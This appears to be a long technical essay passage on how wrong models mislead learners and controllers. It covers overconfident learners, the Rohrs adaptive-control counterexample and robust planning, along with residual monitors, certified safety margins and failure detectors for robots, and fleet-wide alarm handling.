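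If the seller always charges 10, every pair of values for $a$ and $b$ that fits its sales predicts a higher revenue at a price of 2, so it switches. If it always charges 2, the only pair that fits is $a = 40$ and $b = 3$, which predicts a revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so it switches back. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 in one period out of 36 and believes that $a$ is 40 and $b$ is 3.33. These beliefs stay wrong even though it keeps trying both prices.

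These false beliefs cost the seller only about 2% of its revenue. The seller could also discover that its model is wrong by comparing its predictions with its sales at each price, because it expects to sell 6.7 units at the higher price but sells 2. In other cases, a wrong model's predictions match the observations perfectly.

### A gardener who blames the soil

A gardener's harvest, after subtracting the cost of her effort, is

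$$\text{output} = A + f e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2,$$

where $A$ is her skill, $f$ the quality of the soil and $e$ her effort. The best effort is $e = f$. She overestimates her skill by 1 and never revises that belief, but she re-estimates the soil after each harvest. To explain a harvest that is smaller than she expected, her new estimate $\hat f$ has to satisfy

$$(A + 1) + \hat f e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 = A + f e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2,$$

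which gives $\hat f = f - 1/e$. She then adopts this estimate as her next effort.

Suppose the soil quality is 3 and she starts with the correct estimate. Her first harvest is 1 less than she expected. She concludes that the soil quality is only 2.67 and works less. The next harvest also falls slightly short of her prediction, and her effort eventually settles at 2.62. At that level, her predictions match her harvests exactly, because her overestimate of her skill and her underestimate of the soil cancel out.

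The table follows her effort and adds two cases with poorer soil. In the last column, she underestimates her skill by 1 instead.

| Revisions | Soil 3, skill overestimated | Soil 1.9, skill overestimated | Soil 1.9, skill underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.37 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.17 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 0.94 | 2.33 |
| 7 | 2.62 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 2.62 | −0.12 | 2.33 |

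On the better soil, she loses only 0.07 of the 4.5 that the best effort would add to $A$ because of the mistake. On the poorer soil, her effort falls below zero after eight revisions, or to zero if it can't be negative. A steady effort would have to satisfy $e = f - 1/e$, which has no solution when $f$ is below 2. Once she stops working, her harvest is 1 below her prediction every year. She can't explain this by changing her estimate of the soil, because the formula multiplies $f$ by an effort of zero.

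She would have done better without learning. If she had kept her original estimate of the soil, every harvest would have been 1 lower than she expected, but her effort would have been right.

The last column shows why underestimating her skill is less harmful. When the harvest is better than she expected, she thinks the soil is richer than it is and works too hard. But as she works harder, a smaller error in her soil estimate is enough to explain the difference. Her effort overshoots, then falls back and settles at 2.33, where her loss is 0.09.

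### Do people learn like this?

The gardener is a simplified case of a theory by the economists Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack (2018), which predicts the same asymmetry between overconfident and underconfident people. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020) tested the theory on 189 people recruited online. Each person took five short verbal reasoning quizzes. A computer counted only half of their correct answers, but they knew only that the share was fixed, not how large it was. After each quiz they saw only their total mark, so a low mark could mean that they had answered poorly or that the computer counted a small share of their correct answers.

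After each quiz, participants bid for the chance to take another one in which every correct answer would count. The bids showed how many questions they thought they could answer correctly, and Marray and colleagues used these numbers to work out how harsh each person thought the marker was.

Each round, overconfident participants cut the time they spent on a quiz by about 14 seconds more than the others did. In a statistical model, their estimate of the share of correct answers that counted fell by 0.01 per round, or 0.05 over the experiment. However, their beliefs after the first and last quizzes did not differ significantly when compared directly. The beliefs of underconfident participants also did not converge as the theory predicts.

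This is weak support for the theory. The researchers classified people as overconfident from a single guess about their first score, and some people may have revised their opinion of their own ability during the experiment, although the theory assumes they don't. Marray and colleagues mention a separate laboratory study by Goette and Kozakiewicz that supports the theory for both groups. People probably blame outside conditions too much, but the effect in this experiment was small.

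### A controller that adapts until it fails

A more severe version of the problem occurs in *adaptive control*, where a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that a standard adaptive controller could lose control of an apparently harmless system because its model left out fast dynamics. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) analyses a version of this example, known as the *Rohrs counterexample*, in which only one setting adapts.

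The controller's model is a first-order system, meaning that one number describes its state. Its output $x$ responds to the command $u$ according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 2u.$$

The output should follow a target $m$, which responds smoothly to an outside input $r$. The controller uses the command $u = 1.5r - kx$, where the *gain* $k$ determines how strongly it counteracts the output. If the model were correct, $k = 1$ would make the output follow the target exactly. The controller isn't given this value and has to find it by changing $k$ at the rate

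$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma\,x\,(x - m),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. It therefore raises the gain when the output is further from zero than the target on the same side, or when the two are on opposite sides of zero.

In the real system, the command first passes through a component that the model omits. This component responds within about a fifteenth of a second, while the modelled part takes about a second, so omitting it hardly matters when the input changes slowly. But it makes the real system unstable when the gain $k$ exceeds about 17, even though the first-order model is stable for every positive $k$.

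The damaging input is $r = 0.3 + 1.85\sin(16.1t)$, a small constant plus an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second. At this frequency, the modelled part alone would delay the output by about a quarter of a cycle. The omitted component adds another quarter, so the output moves in the opposite direction to the input. No stable gain can then make the output match the target, and the remaining error raises $k$. The constant part of the input tends to lower $k$ towards 1, but its effect is slightly too weak, so the gain slowly rises until the system becomes unstable.

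The frequency of the oscillation matters more than its size. In another simulation, Hussain and colleagues used a slightly larger oscillation at half the frequency. The error stayed small, and the gain never came near its limit.

Their repair, called *projection*, keeps the gain within a fixed range by slowing the adaptation as the gain nears the limit and stopping it there. Under the damaging input, the gain took about 23 minutes to reach a limit of 16.7, and the system then stayed under control. When they removed the limit, the system became unstable.

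For this to work, the range has to be wide enough to include a suitable gain for every first-order system the designer considers possible, and the real system, with its omitted component, has to be stable when the gain stays at the limit. The designer therefore needs to know something about the dynamics the model leaves out because, judging by the first-order model alone, any positive limit would seem safe.

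Hussain and colleagues prove only that the signals stay bounded, and a system with bounded signals can still be controlled poorly. With the gain at 16.7, the output reaches only about 9% of a constant target. In another test, with a constant input of 10, the gain cycled endlessly in and out of the region near its limit.

### Where a small error is expensive

A person with a wrong model can still make the right decisions. Esponda and Pouzo show this with a worker who misunderstands progressive taxation. To put numbers on their example, suppose the tax on an income of $z$ thousand is $z^2/200$ thousand, and the effort of earning that income is as bad for the worker as losing another $z^2/200$ thousand. The best income is 50 thousand, which leaves the worker 25 thousand better off than not working.

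One worker wrongly believes that the tax is a fixed share of income. She earns 66.7 thousand and pays a third of it in tax. She sees no reason to change because she assumes that she would also pay a third of any extra income, when she would actually pay two thirds. She works a third more than is best for her and ends up 22.2 thousand better off instead of 25. Another worker, also wrongly, believes that the tax follows a straight line that need not start at zero. But the line that best fits his experience has the right slope at his actual income, so he earns 50 thousand, the best amount for him. He would be badly wrong about the tax on a much higher income, but this doesn't affect his choice.

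Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, measure how much such errors matter in a standard control problem. "LQG" stands for *linear quadratic Gaussian*. The system is linear, the cost depends on the squares of the state and the command, and normally distributed noise affects both the system and the sensors. If a designer bases the controller on a parameter that is wrong by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is about

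$$\tfrac{1}{2} H \varepsilon^2,$$

where $H$ measures how sensitive the cost is to that parameter. If the error comes from having too little data, doubling the data roughly halves this cost, but a cost that comes from misspecification remains.

In one of their examples, two numbers describe how the command affects the system. The designer estimates the first correctly from data but fixes the second at $1 + \varepsilon$, when its true value is 1. A quantity $\sigma$ sets both the cost of using the controls and the amount of sensor noise. When $\sigma$ is small, $H$ is approximately $2048/\sigma^{3/2}$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, $H$ is about 2 million, and an error of one part in a thousand adds about 1 to the cost. If $\sigma$ is a hundred times smaller, the same error adds about a thousand times as much, as long as the error is small enough for the approximation to hold.

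So better sensors and a lower penalty on control effort make the design more fragile. They lead to an aggressive controller with almost no margin for error, although performance with a perfect model stays nearly constant. Designers can restore some robustness by designing as if the sensors were noisier than they are. Like Brainard's smaller tax cut, this gives up some performance in case the model is wrong.

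Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived and has no immediate physical application, but similar sensitivity occurs in systems that respond strongly to some commands and weakly to others. Even a stable variant of the example showed the same dependence on $\sigma$, though its $H$ was about 800 times smaller.

### When experience does correct the model

The gardener could have worked out both her skill and the soil quality from her first two harvests. Suppose her real skill is 0 and the soil quality is 3. Adding back the amount subtracted for her effort gives 9 at an effort of 3 and 8 at an effort of 2.67. A straight line through these points has a slope of 3, the correct soil quality, and an intercept of 0, her correct skill. She missed this because she refused to revise her opinion of her skill. If she reconsidered it only after her effort had settled, every new harvest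 would give her the same point, and any number of lines fit a single point. She would have to remember her early harvests or vary her effort on purpose.

Control engineers call sufficiently varied data *persistently exciting*. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) describes this as necessary and sufficient for an adaptive controller's parameters to converge to their true values, provided that the model has the right form. Without such data, a controller can follow its target perfectly with the wrong parameters. Because it learns less as its error shrinks, good performance can leave those parameters uncorrected.

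Lee and colleagues describe a nearly optimal controller that collects no information about a parameter that affects how it should act. Adding random variation to the commands solves this. In another of their examples, a moderate amount of variation gave about ten times as much information as the optimal controller alone, and ten times that variation gave about 950 times as much. But each random command is worse than the best one.

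Varying the input can also be dangerous if it varies at a frequency where the model is wrong. In the Rohrs counterexample, the input varied constantly at such a frequency, which drove the gain upwards. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that explores deliberately and tolerates a limited amount of misspecification. The method applies large, carefully chosen commands one at a time, estimates a linear model from the responses and uses that model for control. If the disturbances turn out to be larger than assumed, it starts again with larger commands.

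The method requires *full actuation*, meaning the controller can push every state variable independently. For a system with $d$ state variables, the total size of the model's error can be up to $1/(12\sqrt{d})$ of the total size of the states, which is about 8% for one variable and 4% for four. The bound on how far disturbances can drive the system grows exponentially with $d$, and earlier work shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable. The guarantee is therefore of limited use for a machine that has many state variables and could be damaged during exploration.

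Varying one's actions helps only if the possible explanations predict different observations. The participants in the quiz experiment could have worked harder on some quizzes than on others, but the total mark would still have combined their mistakes with the marker's harshness. A list of which answers were right would have separated the two immediately.

Finally, the learner has to be able to enlarge its set of models. The seller tried both prices indefinitely, but the correct values lay outside the range it considered. If it allowed $a$ to reach 42 and $b$ to reach 4, it could work out both values exactly from average sales at the two prices, and it would charge 2 from then on. But it would have no reason to charge 10 again, so if customers later became willing to pay that much, it might never find out from its sales at the lower price.

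## Detecting a growing residual and planning with a safety margin

A planner can't put every factor into its model, but it can watch for signs that an omitted one is starting to matter. It can also prefer plans that would still work if conditions changed.

### How a monitor raises an alarm

After each action, a monitor subtracts the predicted state from the observed one. The size of this residual means little on its own, since a miss of half a metre is normal for a delivery robot and disastrous for a surgical one. The monitor therefore divides the squared residual by the variance it expects in normal conditions:

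$$d_t = \frac{e_t^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the model is right on average and $\sigma$ is correct, $d_t$ averages 1. The monitor raises an alarm when $d_t$ exceeds a threshold. For several state variables, the formula becomes $e_t^\top S^{-1} e_t$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals.

Suppose the delivery robot predicts how far it will travel in each ten-second stretch, and its residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Then wet leaves shorten each stretch by 0.5 metres on average. The table shows how long the alarm takes to go off for this fault and for a more serious one that shortens each stretch by 2 metres.

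| Threshold for $d_t$ | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, 0.5 m shortfall | Average delay, 2 m shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 10 seconds |
| 9 | 1 hour | 7 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 16 | 44 hours | 2 hours | 20 seconds |

A higher threshold hardly delays the alarm for the serious fault but leaves the monitor almost unable to detect the leaves. Averaging helps with small, persistent errors. The average of 16 residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.125 metres, so a shortfall of 0.5 metres is easy to detect. If the monitor tests one such average every 160 seconds, with a threshold of 9, false alarms come about 16 hours apart. It detects the leaves after about three minutes if they start at the beginning of a batch. But it now can't detect the serious fault until the batch ends either, so a designer might run both tests and accept the false alarms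 from each.

All these figures depend on $\sigma$. If the real standard deviation is 0.7 metres instead of 0.5, the single-step monitor with a threshold of 9 gives a false alarm every five minutes instead of every hour.

### Certifying a margin from experience

A controller can also use its prediction errors to decide how much room to leave for them. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, develop a way to do this for a robot that has to avoid obstacles. A *barrier function* $h$ measures how safe the robot's state is, based on its distance from obstacles and its braking distance, and is negative when the state is unsafe. The controller allows only commands for which

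$$h(\text{predicted next state}) - c \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{present state}).$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, limits how much of its clearance the robot may use up in one step. The margin $c$ allows for prediction errors. If $c$ is too small, the robot may come too close to a wall, and if it is too large, the robot takes unnecessary detours.

To choose $c$, the controller records after each step whether the real clearance fell short of the prediction by more than a candidate margin. It summarises this record in an *e-value*, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. Suppose the designer wants to show that a margin fails less than 10% of the time. In an example from the paper, the controller multiplies the e-value by 1.05 whenever the margin was sufficient and by 0.55 whenever it wasn't. If the margin really failed 10% of the time, the average factor would be

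$$0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1,$$

so the evidence would not grow on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. The controller certifies the margin when the e-value reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the margin never fails. Each failure cancels the evidence from about 12 successful steps.

The 1-in-20 limit covers the entire run, so the controller can check the evidence after every step. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checking would increase the risk of a false result. The observations don't have to be independent either, which matters because the controller's own commands influence them.

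With these factors, a margin that fails 2% of the time typically needs about 84 steps, and one that fails 7% of the time needs about 850. At failure rates between roughly 7.5% and 10%, the evidence tends to shrink even though the margin meets the 10% target. Trakas and colleagues therefore run the test with several pairs of factors and average the results.

A certificate shows only that the failure risk was below the target at some point in the past. In a test on simulated share prices, one margin was certified on day 725, but its risk later rose above the target. To use a certificate for the next step, the designer has to know a limit on how much the risk can rise as the state, commands and disturbances change, and a fallback margin that covers every possible error and always leaves at least one permitted command. An omitted factor could violate either assumption, and the guarantee would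 then no longer apply.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, with 200 runs per controller. The target was a failure risk of at most 30% at every step. The table compares two certified versions of the method against fixed margins and against *quantile tracking*, which adjusts the margin to reach the target on average over time.

| Margin | Average size (fallback = 1) | Average time to cross the maze | Steps that broke the clearance rule | Runs that exceeded the risk target at some point |
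|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% | not given |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, precise limits on rising risk | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Certified, crude limits on rising risk | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fallback | 1 | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |

The certified margins met the target in every run. Quantile tracking often exceeded it, though it was not designed to meet the target at every step. But certification saved time only when the researchers supplied detailed knowledge of the obstacles and disturbances. With crude limits, the robot took as long as it did with the fallback margin.

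The 30% target is also very loose. The paper gives an upper bound on the probability that the robot becomes unsafe during a run. With these settings, the bound reaches 100% just five steps after the earliest possible certificate, so the guarantee offers little assurance about a whole trip. The real probability may be much lower, because an insufficient margin doesn't always lead to an unsafe state.

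### Failure detectors for learned policies

A learned policy that outputs actions without predicting the next state has no residual to monitor, so its designers need another warning sign. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, monitors whether the policy's actions are consistent over time and whether the task is progressing.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors only on successful runs, because nobody can list every way a robot might drop a tool or misfold a towel. The detector scores each moment by how unusual it looks. A method called *conformal prediction* then uses the scores from further successful runs to set the alarm threshold. The designer chooses the largest acceptable share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, and this limit holds if new runs come from the same conditions.

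The detectors were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 50%. The best detector for each task averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy a designer could expect, because the designer would not know in advance which detector is best for a task.

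The guarantee about false alarms no longer held when conditions changed. The researchers gave the real robots a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Some detectors with thresholds set under familiar conditions raised an alarm in most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds set under the new conditions worked better, but setting them requires successful runs in those conditions. Xu and colleagues note that many of the successes were slow or jerky and might reasonably count as failures.

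Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a detector for such changes in *SAFECAST*. The detector estimates the risk of failure at each step from the internal activity of a policy that follows written instructions. They trained it and set its thresholds using additional runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions. They compared it with SAFE, an earlier detector that did not use these runs, on a real robot arm controlled by two policies, π0 and π0-FAST. The *F1 score* in the table combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct.

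| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts failure every time | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies, but with π0 its F1 score was lower than that of always predicting failure. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors because about 58% of the π0 test runs failed, so always predicting failure was often correct, and F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting success. The detectors' scores are also averages over nine thresholds, some of them unsuitable. Still, an operator could not rely on a detector with these results. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST may do worse on changes unlike those in the additional runs, and that it does not restore the formal guarantee.

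### What monitors miss

A monitor can only react to variables it observes. A parcel left at the wrong entrance doesn't trigger an alarm if the robot moved as predicted, and the overconfident gardener's harvests don't either, because the two mistakes cancelled out. Xu and colleagues noticed a related problem in their detectors, some of which seemed to rely on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, and to make little use of the camera images.

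A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow drift. Suppose worn bearings shorten the distance the robot travels in ten seconds by a total of 0.5 metres over 10,000 checks. If the monitor compares each residual with the average of the previous 100, the drift causes a difference of only about 0.0025 metres, which is negligible next to the usual variation of 0.5 metres. Comparing the residuals with a fixed record from the day the robot entered service would reveal the drift, but would also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as new tyres.

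An alarm can also come too late. If a robot slides into a canal, the first large residual may be the fall itself. In tests by Xu and colleagues, one detector typically raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished. That detector compared 256 possible action sequences at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, while the team's own detector took about 0.04 seconds.

### Plans that work in more than one model

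If an alarm may come too late, the planner has to allow for the change beforehand. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out in 2005 how to do this in a *robust Markov decision process*. Instead of a single transition function, the designer specifies a set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible ones. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case,

$$\max_\pi \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} J_T(\pi),$$

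where $J_T(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if $T$ describes the world.

This is easy to compute if the worst case can be different in every state and for every action. The planner can then work backwards from later states, as in ordinary planning, but assumes the least favourable probabilities $p$ at each step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

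Here $V(s)$ is the guaranteed value of state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state after action $a$. This shortcut can make the planner too pessimistic. If the wind could come from any direction, the planner will assume a headwind on every street, both on the way out and on the way back.

Suppose a fast route is worth 10 normally and −20 if the conditions have shifted, while a slower route is worth 6 in both cases. If the probability of a shift is $p$, the fast route is worth $10 - 30p$ on average. The slower one is better when

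$$10 - 30p < 6, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{4}{30} \approx 13\%.$$

A planner that considers only the worst case takes the slower route even when $p$ is 1%, and gives up an average of 3.7 points per trip. A designer can reduce this loss by specifying a range of probabilities. If $p$ is between 1% and 10%, the fast route is worth at least 7 on average, so the planner takes it. If $p$ could be as high as 20%, the fast route guarantees an average of only 4, so the planner takes the slower route.

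A good monitor makes the fast route more attractive. If an early alarm lets the robot switch routes after a shift and finish with −1 instead of −20, the fast route is better as long as the probability of a shift is below about 36%. If the alarm comes only after the damage, that limit stays at 13%.

Neither calculation covers a factor outside the chosen set. Suppose the designer considered only dry streets and snow, and the slower route is worth 6 in both because it crosses the sheltered market square. The planner chooses this route to guard against snow and calculates a worst case of 6. During a street festival the planner still calculates 6, but the robot gets stuck in the square, the one place where the festival can stop it, and ends up with −30.

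Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do use a less strict standard in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*. The designer lists what each action might require or cause, with a probability for each item, and the *robustness* of a plan is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds. Suppose the robot rings at the door, which works unless the building requires a code, and then tries a parcel locker, which might not accept the parcel. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, the plan has a 75% chance of succeeding. If the designer thinks a code is 90% likely, this falls to 55%.

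Adding another attempt makes a plan more robust, but the plan usually takes more time or resources to carry out. The number of models doubles with each uncertain item, so 20 items produce about a million models. The method assumes that a failed action changes nothing, which is reasonable for a locked door but not for a slide into a canal. It also assumes that anything missing from the designer's lists has no effect.

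### Avoiding an error or explaining it

When a prediction is wrong while a robot is carrying out a plan, replanning with the same model can lead the robot back to the same obstacle. *CMAX* (2020) describes a robot arm that has to move an object past an obstacle. In its model, the object is light, so the arm plans to lift it over the top. The object is actually heavy, so the arm gets stuck partway up, and every new plan is the same as the last because the model hasn't changed.

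The planner described there, also called CMAX, changes only the costs and not the model's predictions. Whenever an action leads somewhere the model did not predict, CMAX gives that action in that state a very high cost and plans again. The arm soon tries moving the object behind the obstacle, which works. One failed prediction is enough to rule out an action, whereas learning the true dynamics could take many more observations. In a simulated pushing task, CMAX reached the goal in fewer steps than planners that learned a correction to the model. CMAX resembles the pessimistic methods for learned models, except that it finds the unreliable region while the robot is acting.

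If there are $|S|$ states and the model is wrong about $|X|$ combinations of state and action, CMAX reaches the goal within $|S|(|X|+1)$ steps. With 100 intersections and 3 blocked streets, that is at most 400 moves. The guarantee assumes that actions have fixed results and that the robot always has a path to the goal that avoids transitions already known to be wrong. A door with a spring that the model omits breaks the second assumption, because every step of opening it differs from the model's prediction. With continuous states, CMAX also penalises the same action in nearby states, within a radius the designer chooses. The robot wastes time on repeated failures if the radius is too small, but a radius that is too large can rule out the only way through. CMAX also penalises an action that worked better than predicted, just as it penalises one that failed.

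Ceriscioli and Mohan use causal models to try to identify what has changed. They represent a distribution shift as an *intervention*, a change to one mechanism in the model, such as the effect of the road surface on speed. The planner keeps a joint belief $b(s, \sigma)$ about the current state $s$ and the shift $\sigma$, and updates it after every observation.

For example, suppose the delivery robot considers three equally likely possibilities: nothing has changed, the city has laid cobbles on the hills, or the motor is worn. The table gives the probability of a slow trip in each case.

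| | Nothing changed | Cobbles on hills | Worn motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow on a hill | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Slow on the flat | 10% | 10% | 80% |

After one slow trip on a hill, the robot assigns a probability of 6% to no change, 47% to cobbles and 47% to a worn motor. More trips on hills could never distinguish cobbles from a worn motor. But if its next trip, on a flat street, is at normal speed, the probability of cobbles rises to 74% and that of a worn motor falls to 16%. The robot can then plan a route around the hills. CMAX would have learned only that certain actions on certain hills had gone wrong.

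Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that an unknown shift preserves the structure that standard planning algorithms for partly observed states rely on. The expected value of any fixed plan is a weighted average over the possible states and shifts, so it is linear in the belief. The value of the best plan is then the maximum of these linear functions, as it is without a shift. The paper reports no experiments, and computation could still be slow because the planner has to consider every combination of state and shift.

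This planner needs much more prior knowledge than CMAX. Its designer has to supply the causal structure, the original probabilities and a set of candidate shifts with a prior belief about them. If the real cause is a flat tyre and the candidates don't include one, the robot may assign a high probability to a worn motor instead. CMAX can work without identifying the cause, as long as there is another way to reach the goal. The planner's belief update also treats the shift as constant, so it doesn't allow for a second change during the trip.

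### When stopping is safe

If there is no other way to the goal, the robot can stop or ask for help. Stopping is safe only if the robot can reach a state where it can wait without causing or suffering harm, and can do so with whatever equipment still works before the problem becomes too serious. A delivery robot on a wide pavement usually meets these conditions, while one halfway across a tram line does not.

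*Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* (Albee, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, a small spacecraft that photographs the outside of a space station. If its thrusters are switched off, it keeps drifting because there is no friction to slow it. It needs working thrusters to stop, and they may be what has failed.

In their simulations, the spacecraft had 12 thrusters and a controller that assumed all of them worked. With one thruster disabled, it still completed the inspection, but it strayed 6.5 centimetres from its path on average instead of 2.5 and used 76% more thrust. With four disabled, it veered off course and hit the station. In normal conditions it averaged about 0.25 metres per second and kept at least about 2 metres from the station, so a fault that sent it directly towards the station could leave about eight seconds to detect it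 and recover.

Stopping often as a precaution also uses a lot of propellant. Albee and colleagues estimate that a 10-kilogram spacecraft moving at 2 metres per second needs about 100 grams of propellant to stop and start again. Ten such stops would use propellant equal to a tenth of the spacecraft's mass. In the simulated inspection, pausing at every viewpoint required five times as much thrust as flying past.

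Designers can instead prepare safe states in advance. Cargo spacecraft approach the International Space Station through a series of hold points, where they wait before coming closer. Trakas and colleagues' controller similarly returns to its fallback margin whenever no certificate applies. In both cases, the designer needs to know enough about possible failures to be sure the fallback would still work.

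### When many systems need help at once

A fallback that is safe for one robot can fail when a whole fleet uses it, as happened when Waymo's confirmation requests backed up. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots use the monitor described earlier, and each alarm takes a human operator two minutes to handle. With a single-step threshold of 9, each robot gives a false alarm about once an hour. The fleet then produces 16 alarms a minute, which keep about 32 operators busy on an ordinary day. Averaging 16 residuals reduces the fleet's false alarms to about one a minute, which two operators could handle.

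Now wet leaves fall across the entire city. If the robots start their batches together, about 840 raise an alarm when the first batch ends, 160 seconds later. Even 40 operators can answer only 20 calls a minute, so the last robot waits about 40 minutes. The better monitor makes this worse in one respect, because it detects the problem in nearly all the robots at once. A manager who based staffing on ordinary days would have hired far too few operators.

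Sharing the residuals would make a common shortfall easier to detect. If the robots' errors are normally independent, the average over 1,000 robots has a standard deviation of only 0.016 metres, so an average shortfall of 0.5 metres would be unmistakable after a single check. One operator could then tell the whole fleet to slow down, although a wrong instruction would also affect every robot.

Some robots would still need individual help, and operators should respond to those on tram lines before those on wide pavements. Those still waiting for help must be able to wait safely for as long as the queue might last, which could be far longer than any wait in normal conditions.
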